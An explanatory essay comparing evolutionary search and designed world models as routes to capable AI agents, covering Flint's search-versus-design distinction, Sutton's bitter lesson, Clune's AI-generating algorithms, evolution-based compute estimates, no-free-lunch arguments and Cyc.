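# Evolutionary search and designed world models as routes to capable AI agents

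## What search and design each contribute to an agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot, or a language model that books flights through a web browser. Researchers have pursued two broad routes to capable agents. The first is search, in which they generate many candidates, score each on how well it does, and keep or adjust the ones that score well. Natural selection produced animals in roughly this way, and the field of evolutionary computation has imitated it in software since the 1960s. The second is design, in which they work out how an agent should represent the world and build a system that does so. Some researchers think nobody needs to design this representation because enough trial and error will produce one.

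Almost every working system mixes search and design, so arguments about the two routes easily go wrong from the start. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that beat the strongest chess and Go software in 2017, relies on both trial and error and hand-written planning code. Comparing the routes therefore requires defining a few terms and specifying which part of an agent is under discussion.

### Search and design

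*Search versus design* (Alex Flint, 2020), an essay addressed mainly to AI safety researchers, treats search and design as general ways of engineering anything, including sheds and bridges. In search, an engineer sets an objective and runs a loop with two steps. Construction produces a candidate or alters the current one, and evaluation scores it against the objective. The loop repeats, perhaps millions of times, until a candidate scores well enough, and nobody needs to know why that candidate works.

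Design also involves construction, but alternates it with what Flint calls factorisation. A programmer might write one long function, then notice that forty lines of it fetch a record from a server and retry if the connection fails. She moves those lines into their own function and gives it a one-line description, and from then on she only has to remember the description. Flint calls such a description a "helpful story". It must be simple, meaning easy for a human to grasp (which is not quite the same as short), and accurate, meaning that someone who treats the thing as being that simple won't be harmed or surprised. An artifact and its helpful story together make an abstraction layer. With a standard length of timber, for example, a carpenter knows that she can cut it at an angle and that it won't bend, and she can ignore everything that happened at the sawmill.

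A system can be easy to describe from the outside and still be hard to understand inside. A network that labels photographs as cats or dogs counts as an abstraction layer because it can be described simply as taking in a picture and outputting a label. Flint reserves the term "comprehensible artifact" for something whose parts are themselves comprehensible, all the way down, with only a limited amount of glue between them. A car meets this definition, but the network does not, and neither does a tree, even after centuries of botany.

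Flint argues that search is unlikely to produce separable parts by default. His reasoning is that the great majority of possible valid Python programs are tangled, so a process that selects only for performance will almost certainly find a tangled one. This argument is weaker if search favours some kinds of program over others. Animals, for example, evolved separate organs, and Flint himself suggests that the small capacity of the genome pushes natural selection some way towards separable parts.

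Flint's example is sorting a list of integers, attempted by someone who has never seen a sorting algorithm. One option is to train a neural network. Conditions are close to ideal, since the engineer knows exactly what "sorted" means, can generate unlimited examples, and knows the full range of possible inputs. But even if the network passes every test, that doesn't show that it can sort longer lists or larger integers than the tests contained. To be certain, Flint would trace how numbers pass through the network and write down pieces of pseudocode until he had recovered an algorithm he could check.

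The other option is to write the code. A merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Merging two sorted lists this way produces one sorted list. A list with one item is already sorted, and if the method sorts every list shorter than *n*, it also sorts a list of length *n*. This argument shows that the method works for lists of any length, whereas testing checks one list at a time.

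The example favours design, as Flint admits, because sorting has a known direct solution. Nobody knew how to hand-write a program that tells cats from dogs, but training a network to do it worked. He worries more about whether people can trust an artifact they can't take apart.

In practice the boundary between search and design is not sharp, because designers test things and try again. Flint informally checked his account by noting what he was doing every ten minutes while writing a small software tool for about five hours over three days. The work felt much more like applying recipes he already had than like optimisation. His goal also became clearer as he worked, whereas a search needs its objective at the start. This was one programmer observing himself on an easy job, and he acknowledges that he may have been doing some kind of search without being aware of it.

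### Gradient descent and evolution

Flint counts gradient descent as search. This may surprise readers who think of search as blind guessing, because gradient descent is the method behind nearly all modern neural networks and it is far from blind. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Training changes those numbers to reduce a measure of error, *L*. Writing θ for the whole list of parameters, each step is

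$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

where ∇*L* is the gradient, a list that gives for each parameter how fast the error rises as that parameter increases, and η is a small step size. In Flint's terms, computing the error and its gradient is the evaluation, and the small move is the construction. Factorisation appears nowhere in the loop, so he classes it with evolution.

The difference between the two matters a great deal for other purposes. For example, a model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, and an error of (*a* − 3)² + (*b* + 1)² has its best setting at *a* = 3 and *b* = −1. At *a* = 0, *b* = 0, the error is 10 and the gradient is (−6, 2). With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves both parameters toward their best values, to *a* = 0.6 and *b* = −0.2, and the error drops to 6.4.

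An evolutionary method starts from the same place and makes a random change, say to *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.5. The error is now 8.5, down from 10, so the method keeps the change, even though *b* has moved in the wrong direction. The method scores the candidate only as a whole, so it can't tell which of the two changes helped. With two parameters, a few more trials will correct this. Large networks have billions of parameters, and the gradient gives a separate direction for each one, using only about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network.

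Gradient descent requires the score to depend smoothly on each parameter in a known way, so that the programmer can calculate what a tiny change would do. Evolutionary search needs only the score, so it can change things that have no gradient, such as the number of legs on a simulated robot or the text of a computer program. It also works where the only feedback is a win or a loss.

### A robot in a maze

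A robot in a grid maze can illustrate the remaining terms. It can move north, south, east or west, its sensors detect only the walls around its current square, and its task is to reach the exit. The robot's position is the state of the environment, and each sensor reading is an observation. Many squares have the same walls, so one observation often isn't enough to determine the position, and the robot may need its whole history of moves and readings.

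Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets this up in the standard notation:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, e)$$

The first expression is the policy, π, which is the robot's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability of each action, given the history *h* and the task *g*. The second describes the environment *e*, which here is the maze. It gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action, and it holds whether or not the robot knows anything about it.

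A world model is the agent's own stand-in for that second expression, a representation it can use to predict the results of its actions. Zhu prefers a broader definition that includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. Zhu also notes that people have applied the term to video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a world model. The narrower sense is the one that matters for choosing actions.

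Every useful world model leaves out some detail. A map of the maze can omit the colour of the walls and the texture of the floor. It can even omit the squares and keep only the junctions and the lengths of the corridors between them. Each map is an abstraction, a description that drops detail and keeps what is needed for prediction or action. The details that can be dropped depend on the task. For example, a robot whose job was to repaint the maze would need a map that included the colours.

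Now suppose the robot has to learn. A model-based learner records where each move leads from each square and which moves are blocked, then chooses its moves by following chains of predictions until one reaches the exit. A model-free learner keeps no such record and estimates the value of each action directly. The textbook chapter *Model-Free Methods* defines this approach as reinforcement learning (learning from reward) without explicit representations of transitions and rewards.

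If the robot loses one point per step, the value of an action is minus the number of steps to the exit, counting that action and assuming good choices afterwards. Suppose the robot's current estimate for going east at some junction is −8. It goes east, loses one point, and reaches a square whose best action has an estimate of −3, which suggests that going east is worth −4. Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new figure, for instance halfway, to −6. After enough exploration the estimates settle, and the robot can take the highest-valued action at each square without a map. If someone moves the exit, a model-based robot that learns of the change can plan a new route using the record it already has, but the model-free robot must revise its estimates by exploring again.

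Evolving a policy does not require even the value estimates that Q-learning uses. The textbook section *Evolutionary Algorithms* describes starting with a diverse set of policies, running each in the environment several times, and improving the set over repeated rounds. This method compares policies only by their total rewards, whether a policy went wrong at a single junction or everywhere, while Q-learning learns from every step.

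A world model is explicit if it is a component that an engineer can query, test or replace, as the map might be. Predictive knowledge stored in a network's weights, with no separate component, is an implicit world model. For example, a neural network that learned to steer purely from reward has an implicit world model if a researcher can read the robot's current position, and the position it is about to reach, from the network's internal activity.

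These terms apply no matter who or what made the map. A person could draw it, or the robot could learn it. Whether an agent has a world model is a separate question from whether someone designed that model, and people who argue about design often confuse the two.

### Four parts to ask about

In *Goal*, Johannes Mayer proposes to stop "growing" intelligence with gradient descent and to write its algorithms directly, so that only the world model changes while the algorithms stay fixed and open to inspection. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, replied in a comment that machine learning already works this way. His reply usefully separates what people write from what learning produces. In his description, people write legible code for the learning algorithm that updates an information repository, for the inference algorithm that queries it, and for the set of all forms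 the repository could take. But nobody can read what the repository contains once learning has run for a while.

Byrnes's example is the pretraining of a language model. The repository is the weights of a transformer, the standard network architecture for language. The learning algorithm is backpropagation, which calculates the gradient, and the inference algorithm is a forward pass, one run of the network from input to output. On his account, the same description would hold with other parts, such as a tree search instead of the forward pass or a network of explicit probabilities instead of the weights.

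The question "searched or designed?" has to be answered separately for an agent's learner, the procedure that uses its knowledge, the format of that knowledge and its content. Five systems show how much the answers can vary. An expert system, the classic product of AI in the 1970s and 1980s, draws conclusions from rules that specialists dictated. MuZero, the 2019 successor to AlphaZero, chooses moves as AlphaZero does, by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations from the current position, explores the promising ones further and picks the move that gives the best results.

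| System | Learner | Procedure that uses the knowledge | Format | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written expert system | None; people edit the rules | Designed: a rule-matching engine | Designed: if–then rules | Designed |
| Policy evolved from scratch | Designed: a loop of variation and selection | Designed if the network is fixed; searched if evolution also builds the program | Designed or searched, likewise | Searched |
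| AlphaZero | Designed: gradient descent on games against itself | Designed: Monte Carlo tree search | Designed: network weights, plus coded rules of the game | Rules designed; judgement of moves and positions searched |
| MuZero | Designed: gradient descent on its own games | Designed: Monte Carlo tree search | Designed: network weights | Searched, including predictions of what follows a move |
| Language model | Designed: gradient descent on predicting the next piece of text | Designed: a forward pass for each piece of text | Designed: transformer weights | Searched |

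The learner column is marked "designed" because people wrote the learner and can explain each line of it, even though the learner then searches for content by gradient descent. The tree search in AlphaZero is a designed way of planning a move, whereas search in Flint's sense is a way of making the player.

In the table, people designed the learner in every system that has one, and search produced the content in every system except the first (AlphaZero's rules aside). Byrnes explained the second pattern to Mayer as a dilemma. If programmers have to type in facts like "tires are black", the project is hopelessly impractical. If they don't, a learning algorithm must extract such facts from raw data, and the result will be an enormous structure of unlabelled entities, each linked to others with some probability. Mayer accepted that a world model's size would make it hard to read, but replied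 that someone who understood the learner well enough could force what it learns into particular shapes. If he is right, the room for design in a modern agent is mostly in the format and how it constrains the content. Byrnes doubted that the format would improve safety much.

The division applies only at the level of code that people wrote, because the content of a large network can include procedures as well as facts. For example, a language model can learn a new pattern from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, using a routine that no programmer wrote. Some of what the table lists as content is therefore a learning procedure that search found.

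### The dispute over AlphaZero

The same four questions help clarify an argument in the comments on another of Flint's essays, *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written about the difficulty of training a system to report honestly on things its trainers can't check. Flint took this as a strong case against relying on search alone, and pointed out that most of what people make, from aeroplanes to toothbrushes, comes from design. Christiano replied that in AI, for now, search was working far better than design.

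A commenter, Vaniver, suggested that the size of the gap between search and design depends on the level being compared. Go programs that use search far outperform those that don't. At the higher level, MuZero uses search and AlphaZero uses design, but MuZero performs only somewhat better. Vaniver gave no figures. If the difference at that level is small, using design there sacrifices little performance. Flint adopted the description of AlphaZero as a combination of search and design.

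Another commenter objected that this counts too many systems as hybrids. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 in 2018, learned through PPO, an algorithm that people designed. If designed code somewhere in the system makes AlphaZero a hybrid, then Five is also a hybrid, as are many current proposals for building general AI out of machine learning. The objector suggested that the difference might be that AlphaZero still runs its tree search when it plays. The two systems do differ in this way. The blog post *Truth from Zero* (2017) describes AlphaZero at play as a trained network plus Monte Carlo tree search, and *Thoughts on Esport AIs* (2018) gives earlier Go programs' reliance on the same tree search as its first reason to be impressed by Five. The objector also found the vocabulary awkward, because removing the tree search from AlphaZero would have to be described as removing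 the design and leaving only search.

The reply in the thread accepted that five is a hybrid, and that so is everything else, since biological evolution is the only known case of search at every level. Design also involves search. For example, engineers specify the simple function that many networks apply at each unit, but the research community found that function by trying alternatives. On this view, the distinction worth keeping is that a design comes with an account of why it should work, while a search result is only what someone found by looking.

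That reply concedes more than it needs to. The question still distinguishes between systems when asked about each part, even though asking it about whole systems just makes them all hybrids. Five and AlphaZero both have designed learners, but AlphaZero also has a designed planner and hand-written game rules, while Five chooses its actions directly from a network. The table also shows that AlphaZero and MuZero both use tree search, so the objector in the thread was wrong to think that the search makes AlphaZero more designed than MuZero. They differ in where their world models came from. AlphaZero's search uses the hand-written rules, while MuZero has to learn what follows from a move.

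Calling AlphaZero a hybrid does not help with the objector's remaining complaint, which is Christiano's problem. AlphaZero's designed tree search decides which continuations to examine and how to combine the results, but a trained network still evaluates each position, and the search does not make the reasons for those evaluations any easier to understand.

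## The case for trial and error

Supporters of search usually admit that it is wasteful. They base their case on natural selection, the history of AI research, and a guess about how much of an agent people will ever design by hand.

### Evolution as an existence proof

Natural selection has no idea what it is making, and it made human beings. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, considers this the only approach that anyone can be certain works, because it already has. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, wrote the argument out as premises. The version that concerns search runs roughly like this:

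1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is not hard for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. Before long, people will have computers fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the optimisation that natural selection applied to our ancestors.
4. So, before long, people will be able to produce human-level intelligence by running evolutionary algorithms.

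Another version replaces the third premise with the claim that a problem can't be extremely difficult for engineers if blind evolution could solve it. This version doesn't support search in particular, since engineers could solve the problem by any method.

Premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1. Suppose intelligence takes so much luck that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces it. The inhabitants of that one planet would still find that evolution had produced them. Every evolved civilisation makes this observation, however hard it was for intelligence to evolve, so the observation alone can't show that the process was easy. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

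How much it weakens the argument depends on how to reason from one's own existence, which is unsettled. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two leading answers with a coin toss. On heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and on tails he creates a thousand. You are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from everyone who exists. Everyone in the heads world is in the first ten rooms, but only 1% of people in the tails world are, so you give heads a probability of 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more people in them. This makes tails a hundred times likelier than heads before you consider your room number, which exactly cancels the evidence from the room number and leaves the odds even.

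The Self-Indication Assumption strongly supports premise 2. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so an easy path becomes about 10^1000 times more likely than the hard one just described. Some people will find it suspicious that we could learn so much about biology from so little evidence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, our existence is not evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, so we have to look at details of the evolutionary record that the selection effect does not affect.

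Clever animals evolved several times. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use separately from us. Crows and elephants also evolved their intelligence independently. Observers would not necessarily find intelligence outside their own line of descent, so these cases are evidence that evolving clever animals from simple ones was not very hard. They are weaker evidence about the steps before and after that, because all of these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and octopus brains may work in a way that could never scale up to human intelligence.

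The timing of intelligence on Earth is also evidence of how much luck it required. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion. Suppose evolution had to pass *n* steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the planet's whole habitable life. The chance of completing all of them by time *t* then grows as *t*^*n*, so among planets that succeed at all, the fraction that succeed as early as ours did is about (4.5/5.6)^*n*. That fraction is around a fifth for seven steps and less than one in a billion for a hundred. Intelligence therefore probably did not require hundreds of such steps, although it could have required a few, and the calculation doesn't show how unlikely each of those was.

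Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects do not cripple the argument, and that the Self-Sampling Assumption leaves it with perhaps moderate support. That seems fair. But the argument shows only that search can produce intelligence, and they point out that this doesn't make evolution the only route or the easiest one. It also leaves open premise 3, which concerns the resources the search would need.

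### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues from computer science instead of biology. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, reasons as follows:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, and the change is large over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project.
2. Researchers often build their own knowledge of a problem into their systems, and in the short term this always helps.
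3. In the long run such systems stop improving, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.
5. So researchers should build in only general methods that keep improving as computation grows.

He supports this with four cases. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible sequences of moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game, and they dismissed the result as brute force. Go followed a similar pattern twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, but this proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search at scale and combined it with learning from self-play.

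Speech recognition followed the same pattern after a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. The winners used hidden Markov models, which are statistical and needed much more computation. Computer vision researchers once looked for edges, cylinders or hand-made features, but modern neural networks use none of these.

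The chess case supports trial and error less than it seems to, because the 1997 program's search, like AlphaZero's, was a designed way of choosing moves. It shows the value of using computation, not of finding an agent by search. The other three cases are more relevant because they all involve learning. But they come from fields where games or examples were easy to collect, and it is less clear that the same lesson holds where each trial adds wear to a robot.

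Sutton thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. They should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity. People would still write things such as the rule by which a network learns from its errors and the procedure by which an agent looks ahead. Of the four parts of an agent, he objects to designing the content, and to any format that implicitly includes content. The essay doesn't rule out a world model that the agent learns for itself, and Sutton invented Dyna, an early method for learning one and planning with it.

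Computer vision fits Sutton's advice awkwardly. By his own account, modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. This builds in a symmetry, the assumption that a cat looks the same wherever it is in the picture. Vision transformers, which appeared in 2020, build in much less of this assumption and did better than convolutional networks when trained on very large collections of images, as he would predict. With smaller collections, the built-in symmetry still helped.

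Language models are harder to classify because they use enormous amounts of computation but learn from text that people wrote. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton described them as partly a way of building in human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson. Earlier that year, he and David Silver, a lead researcher on AlphaZero, had argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents would eventually learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

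### Algorithms that generate AI

Sutton leaves the learner to people. Clune reads the same history and concludes that search should produce the learner too:

1. In one field after another, learned solutions have replaced hand-designed ones once there was enough data and computation.
2. The same change has begun in the machinery of machine learning, including network architectures and learning algorithms.
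3. The alternative, which he calls the manual path, requires people to discover every building block of intelligence and then combine them all in one machine.
4. So an AI-generating algorithm, which learns all of this by itself, is more likely to produce general AI first.

For premise 3, he lists more than fifty possible building blocks, including attention, memory, planning algorithms and models of the world, and says the list is far from complete. Combining them may be harder than finding them. A block can work well with some blocks and badly with others, and many are black boxes, so when a machine fails, an engineer may be unable to tell which part to change. The most ambitious attempts he knew of had combined about six to thirteen blocks. He thinks the full job might need an effort like the Apollo programme, and researchers who publish a few papers a year don't tend to work that way.

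His proposal has three parts. The first is to search for architectures, the patterns in which a network's units connect. By 2019, algorithms had found architectures that beat human designs on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that many researchers had spent years optimising for.

The second is to search for the learning algorithm. In one approach, an outer algorithm searches for starting weights from which ordinary gradient descent can learn a new task quickly. In another, it trains a recurrent network, whose activity feeds back into itself, on many tasks that each require learning. The network's weights then stay fixed during a new task, and it learns through changes in its activity. On simple tasks, some of these networks passed tests designed to distinguish model-based learners from model-free ones, though Clune admits that the tests are imperfect. If those results are right, search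 produced both a learner and a world model without anyone specifying either.

The third part, which Clune considers the hardest, is generating the environments in which agents learn. A program that plays itself at Go faces a steadily improving opponent, but it will never learn to drive or write poetry, because its world contains only Go. Rewarding intelligence directly can fail as well. An IQ test would be useless for selecting among bacteria, since they would all score zero, and even a score that varies can lead the search into a dead end. Clune compares this to the invention of the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar and would not have come from rewarding engineers for heating food faster.

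He therefore wants algorithms that keep generating new challenges suited to the current agents, without a fixed final goal. Researchers call this open-endedness. An earlier program by Brant and Stanley kept generating new mazes, each solvable by at least one agent. Clune and his colleagues followed it with POET, which generates obstacle courses together with agents that learn to cross them.

Clune was very uncertain about his conclusion. He thought either path could win and expected the manual one to produce better systems in the near to middle term. His forecast that architecture search would replace human design has not yet come true, at least in that form, since the leading language models are still based on the transformer, which people designed in 2017. These models also learn from a huge body of existing human text, which has largely let their developers avoid the problem of generating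 environments. Clune has kept working on the proposal, and his work includes the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding agent that rewrites its own code.

### What evolution's computation would cost

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat natural selection on a computer. They counted only nervous systems, because an engineer with electric power doesn't need to reinvent metabolism. They assumed 10^19 insects, each with the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, which makes 10^25 neurons alive at any time. They calculated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how much detail goes into each neuron. (Their stated inputs multiply out to about 10^34 at the low end.) The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16 operations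 per second, and they thought that even a century of steady hardware progress would not close the gap.

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra used a similar figure in her 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. According to a summary published by the research group Epoch AI, she assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one did as much computing as a nematode, a tiny worm. Her median estimate for the total since the first neurons is about 10^41 operations. Shulman and Bostrom's figure is instead a rate, which comes to between about 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations over a year. Google's PaLM, a large language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train, nearly 17 orders of magnitude fewer than Cotra's "evolution anchor".

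Cotra gave this anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast. She told the podcast AXRP (2021) that her model's overall estimate of the training computation spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* provides a rough check on the 10^41 figure by estimating how much computation the solar energy reaching Earth could have powered. The result is 6 × 10^40 operations at the efficiency of the human brain, or 2 × 10^40 at that of the whole human body. Ahuja and Schmidt treat both as upper bounds, because most organisms convert energy into computation less efficiently than humans do.

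None of these figures includes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Evolution took place in the physical world, so it needed no simulation. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment built to reward reasoning could be much simpler than nature, and perhaps better for the purpose, but this is a guess. Ahuja and Schmidt originally set out to work on this part of the problem but made little progress.

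On the other side, natural selection wasted a lot of effort on things unrelated to intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and on repeating mutations that had always been lethal. Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, described another source of waste in his 2023 essay *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn*. Selection edits the genome, which sets up a brain's initial wiring and its rules for learning. Nearly everything an animal learns in its lifetime is lost when it dies, so its offspring start again from almost the same place. Pope thinks human abilities grew so fast because language and teaching let each generation keep part of what the last one had learned. Gradient descent avoids this loss because it edits the weights that hold the knowledge and continues from there.

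His account makes the estimates look less daunting. Nearly all the operations in them are brain activity during animals' lives, and that activity affected selection mainly through the number of offspring each animal left. A method that keeps what its candidates learn should need far less computation. Even evolution strategies, which combine the scores of many random variations at each step, use their trials more efficiently than natural selection did. No one knows how much less computation a better method would need. Shulman and Bostrom say that a more efficient search could reduce it by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they doubt that this would be enough to support premise 3.

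Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, thinks it is a mistake to estimate how much computation AI will need from how much biology uses. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He argues that they will also use computation in very different ways, and that not knowing the details is no reason to expect the amounts to match. The amount of computation AI requires falls as people learn more about how to build it.

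This is a good objection to using the amount of computation evolution needed as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to using that figure as a rough estimate of the computation needed to copy natural selection without improving on it. If Yudkowsky is right that knowledge can replace computation, that is also a reason to design at least the learner. The record since then partly supports him. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in 2026, traces most of the error in Cotra's forecast to her assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Her choice of anchors made little difference. But progress was fairly smooth, without the paradigm change Yudkowsky had expected.

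### Two theorems against general learners

Some critics think that search faces a limit in principle, however much computation it gets. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. For methods *A* and *B* that never try the same candidate twice,

$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, A) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, B)$$

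where *f* runs over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates, and *d*ₘ is the list of scores that a method has seen after *m* trials.

A case with three candidates, each scoring 0 or 1, shows why. There are eight possible ways to assign the scores. If you try the first candidate and it scores 1, four assignments remain, and the second and third candidates each score 1 in two of them. You have learned nothing about where to look next. The same is true with a billion candidates, and for a human designer deciding what to try.

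But the theorem gives equal weight to every possible assignment of scores to candidates, and nearly all of these are random, so similar candidates have unrelated scores. In real problems, similar candidates usually have related scores. If a robot walks well, a robot with slightly longer legs will probably walk too, so it makes sense to vary good candidates and keep the improvements. Some methods beat others on problems with this kind of structure. The theorem still rules out a learner that is good at everything. A learner succeeds because its assumptions suit the problems it is given, and those assumptions must come from people or from an earlier search.

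In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024) claim more specifically that nobody can tractably learn human-like intelligence from data. "Tractably" here means in a time that doesn't explode as the problem grows. They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and freely draw perfect examples of situations paired with suitable human behaviour. She only has to find a program, below a certain length, that behaves suitably somewhat more often than chance. They prove that an efficient method for doing this could also distinguish data that some short program fits perfectly from data on which no short program does better than guessing. Given a standard assumption in complexity theory, that second problem is intractable, so the engineer's must be too.

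If a situation has *n* yes-or-no features, there are 2^*n* possible situations and 2^(2^*n*) possible behaviours, or ways to assign a yes-or-no response to each situation. With only ten features, the number of possible behaviours has more than 300 digits. No feasible set of example conversations could cover more than a tiny fraction of what might be said in a real one.

The proof requires a method that works on any data the engineer might face. In a 2024 reply, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objected that human behaviour is one particular source of data, with its own regularities, and that nobody has shown it to be among the hard cases. The performance of language models suggests that much of it isn't, because they predict what people write far better than chance after an amount of training that companies can afford. Van Rooij and her colleagues regard such systems as at best decoys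 for human-like intelligence, and predicting text may be the easy part. Whether the rest of human behaviour has structure that a learner can exploit is an empirical question that a worst-case proof can't settle.

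## The case for designing the world model

Sutton thinks researchers should stop building their own knowledge of the world into AI systems. Other researchers think people should design at least part of an agent's world model in advance, but they disagree about which part. Some want people to write down the facts. Others want people to design how the agent learns and stores facts, but let it learn the facts itself. A third group lets the agent write its own model as a computer program. These proposals rest on largely the same argument, but an objection that defeats one may not apply to the others.

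### Why keep a separate model

In the 1983 Atari game Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) point out in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that someone who has learned the game can change goals at once. If you asked her to finish as close as possible to 300 points, or to die as quickly as she could, her first attempt would be decent. A model-free learner trained to maximise points can't do this, because its value estimates only predict future points.

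Like the model-based maze robot whose exit moved, an agent with a world model can keep the model and change only the goal. If *C* measures how bad a state is, the agent looks for the actions that minimise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t), \qquad \text{where } s_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(s_t, a_t)$$

Pred is the world model, and the goal appears only in *C*. Everything the agent has learned about ice floes is in Pred, so the agent keeps that knowledge when the goal changes.

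A world model also lets an agent predict that an action would be a mistake before taking it. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) gives the example of a self-driving system that may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast makes the car skid. A person who knows roughly how heavy objects move can predict the skid and slow down. Real trials are also slow, and as Zhu notes, many situations can't be reset to the same starting conditions.

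The last argument for design is that it can limit learning to what nobody knows yet. An engineer who knows how the joints of a robot arm connect can write those equations down and let the robot learn only the friction in each joint. Learning those few numbers takes much less data than learning how the whole arm moves. However, any mistake in the equations remains no matter how much data the robot collects.

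Even so, a world model may not be worth having, because prediction is sometimes harder than acting. For example, a fielder can catch a ball by running so that it stays at a steady angle in her view, without working out where it will land. The case for a world model is strongest when goals change often and mistakes in the real world have serious consequences.

### Writing the facts down

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in Austin, Texas, in 1984. The expert systems of the time worked well on their own subject but failed absurdly outside it. Lenat liked to say that a medical program, given a description of a rusty old car, might diagnose measles. He thought such programs lacked common sense and that people should enter it by hand.

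His staff wrote statements in a logical language called CycL, mostly facts too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia, such as that people stop buying things once they are dead. An inference engine then combined the statements to answer questions. Since a statement can be true in one setting and false in another, the staff divided the knowledge into contexts. For example, Dracula is a vampire in the context of the novel, even though vampires don't exist in the context of everyday life.

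An often-told story from Cyc's early years illustrates the difficulty. Cyc contained the rule that people have no electrical parts. Given a text about a man called Fred shaving with an electric razor, it treated "Fred while shaving" as an object that included the razor, and output a question about whether Fred was still a person. Someone then had to add the missing knowledge, and there were always more gaps to fill.

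People designed Cyc's inference engine, its format and nearly all of its content. In the 1980s, Lenat estimated that he would need a few hundred thousand rules, and he expected that by the mid-1990s Cyc would have enough knowledge to learn mostly by reading. By his death in 2023, it held more than 25 million statements, after around 2,000 person-years of work. It had some commercial customers, but it never came close to learning most of what it needed by itself.

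Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, counted Cyc among AI's notorious failures in his book *The Master Algorithm* (2015). Lenat and Gary Marcus still defended the approach in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), arguing that a person can audit every step of Cyc's reasoning and trace where each fact came from. They admitted that general inference in a language as expressive as Cyc's is far too slow, which is why Cyc relied on many specialised reasoning programs. They proposed combining Cyc with language models.

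Cyc is commonly thought to have failed at its main goal, and it's hard to disagree, since language models have learned much of the same common sense from text. But Cyc relied on two assumptions, that people could enter common sense by hand and that logic was the right format for it, and we can't tell from the outcome how much each contributed to the failure.

David Dalrymple (davidad) also relies on models people can read in his current plan. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency budgeted £59 million for his programme, Safeguarded AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he wrote with many co-authors, describes three components: a mathematical world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier. For an electricity grid, experts would write down how the generators and lines behave, with AI systems helping to draft the model. They would then state a requirement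 in the model's terms, for example that the chance of a blackout must stay below some figure. An AI system would have to produce a control policy and a proof that the policy meets the requirement, and a simple program would check the proof.

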